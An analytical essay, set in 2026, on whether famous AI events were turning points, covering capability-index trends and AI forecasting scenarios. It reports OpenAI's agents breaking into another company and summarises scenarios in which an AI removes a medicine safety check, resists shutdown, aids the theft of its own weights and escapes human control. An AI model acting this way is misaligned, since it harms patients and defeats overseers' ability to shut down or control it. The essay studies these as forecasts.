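On one reading, the breach led the company to pause for the first time, rebuild its controls and pause again over something smaller. It also put AI agents at the centre of American politics within ten weeks. On another reading, the breach was the best-known event in a run of incidents and capability gains that would have produced much the same debate without it. Anthropic's call for a way to pause, the Commerce Department's order and probably the FTC's inquiry came before the breach. Astra's rating, the September incident and GPT-6.1's test results came afterwards, but each had its own cause.

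The first reading fits OpenAI's behaviour better, and the second fits the wider debate about slowing down. The responses also affected one another. For example, Florida's attorney general cited Axios' reporting on other incidents when he asked a court for an order against OpenAI in September, so the Hugging Face breach alone doesn't explain every later lawsuit.

If laboratories published the dates of their incidents and the number of tests they ran each month, researchers could see whether the incident rate was already rising in the spring. California's lawsuit might produce internal documents showing whether OpenAI had planned its new controls before July, as Musk's lawsuit produced the testimony about the board crisis. The FTC's records would show whether the inquiry's scope changed after 21 July.

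The best test of whether the effects last will come when OpenAI badly wants to release a model while a competitor is ahead. If it still pays for the extra monitoring and still stops runs when an alarm goes unexplained for half an hour, the breach will have changed how at least one leading company trains AI. If Congress or a court requires such controls at every laboratory and cites the breach as a reason, the case for calling it a turning point will be much stronger.

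## Developments recognised late, misjudged or never hailed

About six weeks after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI called it a warning shot. Quick verdicts on AI events have a poor record. Commentators have announced revolutions that did not last, people inside OpenAI expected very little of ChatGPT, and hardly anyone commented at the time when AI progress began to speed up in 2024.

Old judgements are hard to check because of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once we know how something turned out, that we saw it coming. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated it in 1975. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the same students to recall their estimates. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events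 they believed had happened. Statements from the time are therefore better evidence of what people expected than later interviews.

### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT in November 2022 were modest. The company called it a "research preview" and the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems, meaning one release in a series, VentureBeat reported. Sam Altman had higher hopes for the long run. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, he called it an "early demo of what's possible" and expected such models to become a big deal in how people use computers.

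OpenAI's employees didn't expect ChatGPT to attract many users. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted a press account of a staff betting pool on how many people would try it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch.

The betting story comes from an employee and appeared a year later, when "low-key research preview" was already a company joke on laptop stickers. The exact number deserves some caution, but the story fits what OpenAI wrote on the day.

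Former OpenAI director Helen Toner said in a podcast that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024), and she repeated the claim in testimony played at the Musk trial (Daily Journal, 2026). According to court notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), she had seen screenshots and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed.

Toner counts this as an example of Altman's resistance to oversight. A possible, more innocent explanation is that managers expected as little as the betting staff did and thought a demo of a slightly improved model wasn't board business. Both could be true, and we can't tell from the launch alone how much each contributed.

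Expectations were low partly because insiders had known the technology when it was bad. Greg Brockman testified that Elon Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). Robertson and colleagues report Mira Murati as saying that when OpenAI developed its GPT models, nobody had any sense that they could become commercial products.

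Outside specialists also had reservations. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the week after the launch, praised ChatGPT's finesse and coherence but concluded that it hadn't overcome the weaknesses of other language models. This technical judgement was correct, since ChatGPT did make things up and its training closely followed InstructGPT's. But a small technical improvement can have a large effect if it makes a product good enough that ordinary people want to use it, and knowing the technology well was little help in predicting that.

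### Two verdicts on DeepSeek R1

Reactions to R1 erred in the other direction. On the morning of the market crash, the headline of Hetzner (2025) was *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. Andreessen also called R1 one of the most amazing breakthroughs he had ever seen, according to The Tribune's *DeepSeek's R1*. A year later, at Davos, Demis Hassabis called the response "a massive overreaction in the West" (Siegler, 2026, *DeepSought*).

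Nvidia's shares had recovered by then, so Hassabis might simply have been wise after the event. But on 10 February 2025, two weeks after the crash, he had already called the claim that DeepSeek built its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", as reported by Sun and Mackenzie (2025), in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*. He runs a rival laboratory and had every reason to play R1 down. Still, he committed himself before anyone knew what would happen to spending on chips. (DeepSeek had stated what its figure left out, so "misleading" is a fairer description of how other people used it.)

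Andreessen was praising the model, while Hassabis was criticising the response to it. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures the model itself, combining the results of many tests into one score on a scale that gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. By this measure, R1 came very close to the frontier but didn't advance it. Epoch AI puts it at 139.7, compared with 142.7 for o1, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier.

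DeepSeek hasn't been as close to OpenAI since. Its best model of August 2026 scored 155.2, about the same as an OpenAI model from the previous December, so its lag had grown from five weeks to eight months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, a level OpenAI had passed about four months earlier. These lags are rough, because most scores have a margin of error of two or three points, but they don't suggest that R1 began a steady Chinese advance past American companies.

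Siegler calls the episode a "hiccup" and notes that DeepSeek's app, which had overtaken ChatGPT in January 2025, was outside the top 500 in the American App Store a year later. But he thinks R1 made American companies reconsider their assumptions about scale and helped China take the lead in open models. Andreessen's enthusiasm is better justified as a comment on R1's published method and weights than as a forecast about the race between the two countries.

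### AutoGPT and the six-month pause

Two things that people hailed in the spring of 2023 faded much faster than R1.

On 30 March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user gave it a goal, such as researching a market and writing a report. The model then wrote a list of tasks, tried the first by searching the web or running code, read the result, revised the list and went on to the next task. Within about a month, more than 100,000 people had starred it on GitHub, the website where programmers share code, and some admirers saw it as an early form of general AI.

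AutoGPT often repeated itself, lost track of its goal and ran up large bills. Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a job takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The project survived as a tool for building automated workflows, but it never became the independent assistant its admirers had expected. *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) still listed the absence of real "agents" among the year's themes, 21 months after AutoGPT came out.

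AutoGPT's design was sound, however, and its admirers were right about where the technology was going, though about two years too early. The coding agents that became popular in 2025 also run a model in a loop and let it use tools.

The open letter of March 2023 asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter, not agreeing to pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4. In July, before the six months were up, Musk announced his AI company, xAI.

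The letter failed completely as a request to the laboratories. It did better as publicity, because it also asked for regulators, audits and public money for safety research, and governments began to provide some of these within the year. OpenAI first paused training over safety concerns more than three years later, after its own agents had broken into another company. There is no good evidence that the letter contributed to that decision.

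### Counting who noticed

Specialists notice most developments, so the claim that nobody noticed one is usually false. One explicit measure of attention is Huynh and colleagues' weekly count of Bluesky posts about AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. The posts come from people in AI-related and academic communities, who probably pay more attention to new models than the general public does.

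DeepSeek had the largest spike in posts, but it was brief. ChatGPT usually drew the most posts until early 2026, with a spike when GPT-5 came out. Posts about Grok and Gemini rose briefly around particular events. Posts about Claude, by contrast, rose in early 2026, before either of the two Claude-related events the researchers had marked, and stayed high.

The series starts too late to cover developments from 2024 or earlier. For those years, the best substitutes are specialists' published judgements and how long it took anyone to report a change.

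### The acceleration of 2024

The best available AI models improved much faster after 2024 than before. The table shows some of the models that held the record on Epoch's index, using the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

| Release date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (update) | 127.6 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
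| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

In an earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI searched for the date of the change. It took the 17 models that had set a record since December 2021 and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the break:

score = *a* + *bt* before the date *T*, and *a* + *bt* + *d*(*t* − *T*) afterwards

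Epoch fitted the interrupted time series equation without the term for a jump. Of the 5,000 dates it tried, 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The nearest release was the GPT-4 Turbo update of the following day, which is not generally remembered as historic.

There is decent evidence of a speed-up, but its date is very uncertain. When Epoch repeated the search on randomly resampled data, 90% of the estimated dates fell between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024, and the later slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. Two lines fit better than one in about 90% of the resamples on one standard criterion and about 80% on a stricter one.

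Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, more than three weeks after Epoch's range of dates ends, which seems to rule them out.

The form of the equation may explain the mismatch. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which improved by 14 points a year, and to all other models, which improved by 6. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. If both lines are extended backwards, they cross 4.7 / (14 − 6) ≈ 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. An equation that forces the two lines to meet will therefore tend to put the break in early 2024, even if nothing changed until September.

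Progress does seem to have sped up before September, though. Among models without reasoning, the record score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo update. It then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Part of this contrast could be due to error in GPT-4's score, which could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130. If the true score was 122, early growth was about 5 points a year instead of 1, but later growth was still faster, at about 11. Most likely, models without reasoning began to improve faster in the spring or summer of 2024, and reasoning models then brought a jump in scores and even faster growth.

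Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up on four measures, judging each type of curve by how well it predicted later results. It found an acceleration in the index, in a set of mathematics tests and in the length of task that models can complete. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. If one of those curves is right, the speed-up was gradual and had no particular starting date. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data on non-reasoning models.

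The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Progress in writing or in judging legal arguments may not have sped up as much. A point on the index, like a point of IQ, isn't a fixed quantity of ability, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how Epoch built the scale.

The possible acceleration in AI progress took a long time to recognise. METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, suggested in March 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's analysis came at least 20 months after the date it estimated for the change in trend. Some delay was inevitable, because the data needed to see the change didn't exist yet in April 2024.

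### Why R1 got the attention for reasoning

The technology press covered the release of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and Willison (2025) credits o1 and o1-mini with starting the "reasoning" revolution. But o1-preview was at first available only to paying ChatGPT customers, who could send it a few dozen messages a week, and OpenAI hid the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 for free and showed its reasoning to everyone. Millions of people therefore saw a model's reasoning for the first time in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had introduced the method.

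DeepSeek's own models show how much the method improved performance. R1 started from the same base model as V3 but scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, compared with V3's 133.1. The extra training added 6.6 points, about as much as a year of progress among ordinary models, for a reported $294,000 in chip time. Most of the commentary that January was about V3's cost, but the gain from V3 to R1 was a better guide to the next two years, because every leading laboratory was about to put far more computing power into the same kind of training.

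Specialists had less reason to be surprised. According to Understanding AI, they had been following DeepSeek for more than a year, and V3 received a fair amount of attention in December but did not seem like a major shock.

### Coding agents

Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025 as a "limited research preview", much the same words OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. The release was the second item in the announcement of a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a window for typing commands. It reads the files in a programmer's project, changes them, runs the tests, checks what failed and tries again. Huynh and colleagues didn't include its release among the seven events they marked.

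In his review of 2025, published on 31 December, Willison called the quiet release of Claude Code about ten months earlier the year's most important event. By March 2026 he was also labelling blog posts "November 2025 inflection", a reference to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Willison, 2026). In May he told a conference that "the real news from November was that the coding agents got good", and that this had taken a little while to become clear, according to *Link* (2026), a blogger's summary of the talk.

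Willison's two dates are nine months apart, which shows how hard it is even for a close observer to date the moment. Epoch's index doesn't help, because November 2025 looks ordinary on it. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's new model that month, scored 150.0, no more than GPT-5 had in August. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the record with 153.1, slightly below the trend.

A smooth improvement can still feel sudden to users. A 20-step job succeeds 12% of the time when each step is 90% reliable, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. Somewhere in that range, a programmer stops checking every line and starts handing over whole tasks. The index also averages over many kinds of test, so it could miss an improvement specific to programming.

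Anthropic's figures suggest that use took off even later. The company put Claude Code's annualised revenue (the latest month's multiplied by twelve) at more than $500 million in early September 2025, $1 billion in November and more than $2.5 billion in mid-February 2026, which it said was more than double the figure at the start of January. Revenue must therefore have been below $1.25 billion at New Year, so it grew by less than a quarter between November and January and then doubled in about six weeks, as did the number of weekly users. Both increases coincided with the rise in Bluesky posts about Claude.

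The figures come from the company itself, there are few data points, and some customers may have been waiting for new annual budgets. But the order of events is fairly clear. The tool came out in February 2025, the models improved in stages, revenue reached half a billion dollars a year while few people outside programming were paying attention, and the steepest growth came about a year after the release.

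Claude Code's release probably didn't decide any of this, except perhaps for Anthropic. Programmers already had a few similar tools, and OpenAI released its own, Codex CLI, seven weeks later. Without Claude Code, the same models would have reached programmers through another program. By November 2026 Willison's blog carried an article titled "Three LLM inflection points in twelve months", so specialists who were slow to recognise the first turning point in coding may now be too quick to identify new ones.

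### The papers of 2020 and 2022

ChatGPT depended on two lines of research that its users had never heard of.

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

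*L* is the loss and *C* is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. A thousand times as much reduces it by 29%. These gains look small, but they were predictable over a huge range, so a company could train a few small models and extrapolate from their results to estimate the loss of a very expensive one before paying for it. Four months later, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor.

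In March 2022, DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Its Chinchilla model had a quarter of the parameters of its earlier model, Gopher, and beat it on most tests. Epoch AI gives Chinchilla 111 points and Gopher 104, although the margins of error for models that old are wider than the gap.

The same month, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had trained InstructGPT. People who compared answers preferred those from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training on human feedback had done more to produce answers people liked than making the model over a hundred times larger.

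Researchers read these papers closely, and laboratories acted on them within months. Google had access to all of them, but its managers didn't declare a "code red" until December 2022, when the public was already using ChatGPT. On Epoch's index, the GPT-3.5 series had set its record in March 2022, so ChatGPT's release didn't advance the frontier.

A product attracts attention more easily than a method or a change in the rate of progress. It has a name and a launch date, which a change in the rate of progress lacks. Anyone can try it and post a screenshot, and a journalist can describe what it does without explaining how it works. A method usually reaches the public months or years later as part of a product, and the product gets the credit.

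### Whether the famous releases made the methods important

A sceptic could reply that training on human feedback owes its prominence to ChatGPT, not the other way round. If ChatGPT hadn't shown millions of people what the technique could do, it might be considered minor today, and historians of AI might be writing about a different paper from 2022.

The claim that quiet developments matter more than famous ones is partly right. But thousands of papers and tools appeared just as quietly in those years and had no lasting influence, so a quiet beginning is no sign of importance. Anyone who picks out Claude Code or the scaling laws today does so because of what followed. A fair test of the claim would need a list of developments drawn up in advance, and nobody seems to have made one.

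Without some form of training on instructions and feedback, GPT-3.5 would have continued a user's text instead of answering it, and a free web page for it would have attracted far fewer people. The training method would still have reached the public without ChatGPT, because Anthropic's Claude and DeepMind's Sparrow also used human feedback.

The individual papers were replaceable as well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published work on learning from human preferences in 2017, and Google trained models to follow instructions in 2021. If Ouyang and colleagues had never written their paper, someone else would probably have published something similar within a year or so. The lasting change came from a line of research that several laboratories were pursuing, so it's hard to credit to one paper or one launch.

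The objection is much weaker against the acceleration of 2024, because test scores don't depend on how famous a model is. The record on Epoch's index rose regardless of public attention. Fame may have helped fund the progress, since ChatGPT and its rivals brought in the money for larger experiments. But most of the acceleration came from a method that OpenAI was already selling when R1 made it famous.

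## Whether these cases count against plots built on one event

None of the famous events since 2022 clearly changed the course of AI by itself. That looks like bad news for stories such as *AI 2027*, in which humanity's survival depends on one vote. The argument against them has three steps:

1. Events that people called decisive mostly sped up or revealed changes that were already under way.
2. Future events will resemble them.
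3. So a plot that depends on one event is unlikely to come true.

The first step is fairly sound, but whether each event was a turning point depends on which outcome we consider. The OpenAI crisis hardly affected the pace of AI development, but it removed three of the four directors who had been willing to dismiss Sam Altman. Someone who mainly cares about who supervises OpenAI could reasonably call it a turning point.

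MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, supports the first step with regard to public opinion. It questions plots in which a country suddenly "wakes up" to AI. The essay acknowledges that ChatGPT changed minds suddenly, but says most people only came to believe that AI was probably important, without thinking through what would follow. It still predicts that humans will lose control at about the same time as in *AI 2027*, so its doubts about these plots don't reflect general scepticism about the scenario.

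The conclusion is true, but it is a weaker objection than it sounds, because every detailed story is unlikely. If a plot contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team accepted this trade-off between detail and likelihood. For example, they gave the AI systems in their scenario a specific set of goals that they thought had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

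A story without any dramatic events would be unlikely too. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always chooses the most likely next month will never include such an event, but over 30 months the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The MIRI essay criticises *AI 2027* for being "unrealistically smooth", with no war, terrorist attack or sudden change in the law to slow things down. A forecaster should therefore expect some shocks while doubting any particular one, though a shock need not be a turning point.

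That leaves the second step, which has the least support.

### Why the future might not resemble the cases

In the cases so far, a lead of a few months didn't let one company overpower the others, but this might change if AI progress became much faster. By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI systems make its algorithmic progress 25 times faster than people could alone. At that speed, two months bring as much progress as people alone would make in just over four years. Defence officials in the story wonder whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent defenceless. Open-weight models wouldn't help rivals much either. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that if the leaders pass the human level within a year or two, the open models of that time will be only somewhat better than the best ones of 2025.

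I think this is the best objection, and there is some recent evidence for it. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, and their result depends heavily on METR's estimate.

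Even if they are right, 1.7 is far below 25. A two-month lead at 1.7 times the usual speed equals about three and a half months of ordinary progress, a gap competitors have often closed. The cases are therefore a reasonable guide to AI development at roughly the speed of late 2026, but a poor guide if development becomes ten times faster.

Rising costs might also concentrate power. If only two or three companies can afford to train the best models, fewer people will make the important decisions. CFG warns that power may concentrate in the companies that control models, chips and data centres. But so far the leading developers have stayed close in capability despite much higher costs. The MIRI essay attributes this partly to researchers changing jobs, talking at parties and publishing results, and to spies stealing secrets.

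A government could concentrate power much faster than costs do. In *AI 2027*, the White House has a contingency plan to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Such an order would be a good candidate for a turning point, but nothing like it happened in the cases from 2022 to 2026.

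The OpenAI board's failure is similarly weak evidence about people in a stronger position. The directors didn't control the staff, the money or the computers. A president with emergency powers or a founder with most of the shareholder votes might control enough of these to succeed.

Finally, some effects may take decades to appear. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply about half of American factories' mechanical power until around 1920. Four years may also be too short to judge ChatGPT's effects. This is a good reason not to call its release unimportant, but it doesn't support a plot in which one event decides everything within months. If an effect takes forty years, thousands of other people have time to strengthen, redirect or stop it.

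### What the branch point is for

A branch point may also be meant to explain a choice, in which case it's a mistake to judge it as a prediction. Just before the vote, *AI 2027* says that its writers are "not particularly attached to this particular scenario" and invites readers to write their own branches from wherever they think the story first goes wrong.

Lifland says the team wrote two endings partly to show what success might look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were, and hoped that two would appeal to more readers.

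This is a good defence of the 6–4 vote, but it doesn't cover the whole scenario, because the writers also state that their "goal is predictive accuracy". They predict that AI could automate its own research within about a year and that a small group would then have very little time to decide what to do. Past cases can count against those predictions, but only weakly, for the reasons above.

The format can also make the vote look more powerful than the writers think it is. Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the slowdown ending. The team tried for a while to write a version that would still end well if alignment (making an AI's goals match what its developers intend) took longer than two or three months, but they couldn't make the international politics realistic. The MIRI essay goes further and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic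 miracles".

Suppose survival requires a vote to slow down and three lucky events, each with a 50% chance. The vote then raises the chance of survival from zero to 0.5³, or about 12%. That would be a very large effect for one vote, but a reader who sees one good ending and one bad ending could easily think the vote raises the chance to 100%.

### How little four cases can prove

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a small number of cases. If something happened in *s* of *n* past cases, the estimated chance that it will happen in the next one is:

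(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If none of the four main events (ChatGPT, the board crisis, R1 and the Hugging Face breach) was decisive, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 17%, that the next such event will be.

The rule assumes that each event has the same unknown chance *p* of being decisive and that, before we look at any cases, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Four indecisive events in a row have a probability of (1 − *p*)⁴, so seeing them makes low values of *p* more plausible. The estimate is the average of *p* after this adjustment, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

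∫*p*(1 − *p*)⁴d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)⁴d*p* = (1/30) / (1/5) = 1/6

These four events give little reason to avoid stories about a decisive one, because a 17% chance per event is quite high if such events keep coming. By the same reasoning, the chance that none of the next *m* events is decisive is 5/(5 + *m*), which is 50% for the next five. The four events came about 15 months apart on average, so another five would take roughly six years. Taken at face value, the record implies an even chance of a decisive event by about 2032.

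The result also changes a lot with small changes in how we count:

| How we count | Decisive events | All events | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four was decisive | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| Leave out the breach, as too recent to judge | 0 | 3 | 20% |
| Count the breach as decisive | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| Add Sputnik, and count only it as decisive | 1 | 5 | 29% |

The rule's assumptions are doubtful here too. Beforehand, hardly anyone would have found a 90% chance that a typical headline event is decisive as plausible as a 5% chance. Someone who started with the scepticism of a person who had already seen eight indecisive events would estimate 1/14, or about 7%.

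The chance also isn't the same each time if AI systems are becoming more powerful. The events aren't independent either. For example, ChatGPT's success helped make OpenAI so valuable that its employees had a lot to lose when the board dismissed Altman.

Choosing events for their fame could bias the estimate in either direction. Commentators exaggerate many dramatic events, which would make the estimate too low for events in general. But a decisive event is more likely to become famous eventually, which would make the estimate too high. A choice inside a laboratory, such as skipping a safety test, could be decisive without outsiders hearing of it for years. No historical record can include an event that killed everyone, although this matters little for the period since 2022, because AI systems have probably been too weak to cause one.

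Even without these problems, four cases can't rule out much. If 30% of such events were decisive, there would be a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that none of the four would be.

### How scenario writers have changed their plots

Some revisions since *AI 2027* make single decisions matter less. In the AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario, Steven Veld gives OpenBrain two close competitors and lets Agent-4 resist shutdown. He keeps the 2027 date so that readers can see the effect of these two changes.

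In Veld's story, four hospital patients die after an AI system removes a safety check from the software that dispenses their medicine. The deaths make the public and the government more ready to act when a whistleblower exposes Agent-4 a few months later. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and the company obeys. But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy, which soon spreads its weights across the internet. After drone strikes and nuclear threats, the rival AI systems agree to divide the universe, and humans get a quarter of it.

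The President's order resembles the vote to slow down in *AI 2027*, but comes too late to contain Agent-4. In a comment on Veld's scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo admits that the earlier slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. If he is right, a vote in October 2027 might settle much less than it does in the original story.

Veld was surprised that his ending turned out so similar to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, given how different the middle was. The similarity could mean that underlying conditions matter more than particular events. But he had borrowed the idea of a treaty-enforcing AI from *AI 2027*, and he acknowledges that the similarity may only reflect a lack of imagination. He also says that the treaty could have collapsed and that he had it hold largely because that was easier to model, so his ending is not necessarily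 the one he thinks most likely.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project also checked its own predictions and found that measures such as test scores, revenue and computing power had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. One clear miss was the top American company's lead over its rivals, which was at most two months rather than the predicted three to nine.

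In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly earlier forecasts than before in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, mainly because of METR's report, all the forecasters in the group expected that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Even in their most aggressive August model, the chance of so much acceleration by November was less than 4%. The report changed their minds within days or weeks, but the speed-up it revealed had already happened.

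The argument from past cases applies least to the group's plan for a deal between the United States and China, which *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. A plan can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, so critics have to show that it wouldn't work or that another plan would be better.

### What a writer can do within a plot

A writer can make a decisive event more believable by first describing the trend that led up to it. CFG lists the assumptions behind each of its scenarios before telling the story, so a reader of "Plateau" can see that the disappointing training run mostly confirms those assumptions.

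Listing everyone who could block a decision also helps. For the vote to stop using Agent-4, the list would include the engineers who have to switch it off, the executives who might delay, the President, rival companies that might carry on and Agent-4 itself. The writer should explain why each one goes along with the decision or can't prevent it. A list headed by the staff and Microsoft would have helped OpenAI's directors in November 2023.

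The most useful test is probably to delay the event by a year, or remove it, and work out what changes. The committee's vote in *AI 2027* passes this test, because a vote in October 2028 would be far too late. The AI systems would already have escaped human control.

Readers may barely remember that China steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027, but the theft is why DeepCent is only two months behind when the committee meets. In mid-2026 it was about six months behind. Without the theft, the committee would probably have had more time, and the main argument against slowing down would have been much weaker. The guards who failed to protect Agent-2 may therefore have mattered as much as the two committee members who vote differently in the two endings.

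Writers could also include a false alarm, such as a market crash that the characters call historic but that reverses within months. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more strange events, but notes that each would have given critics something else to call implausible.
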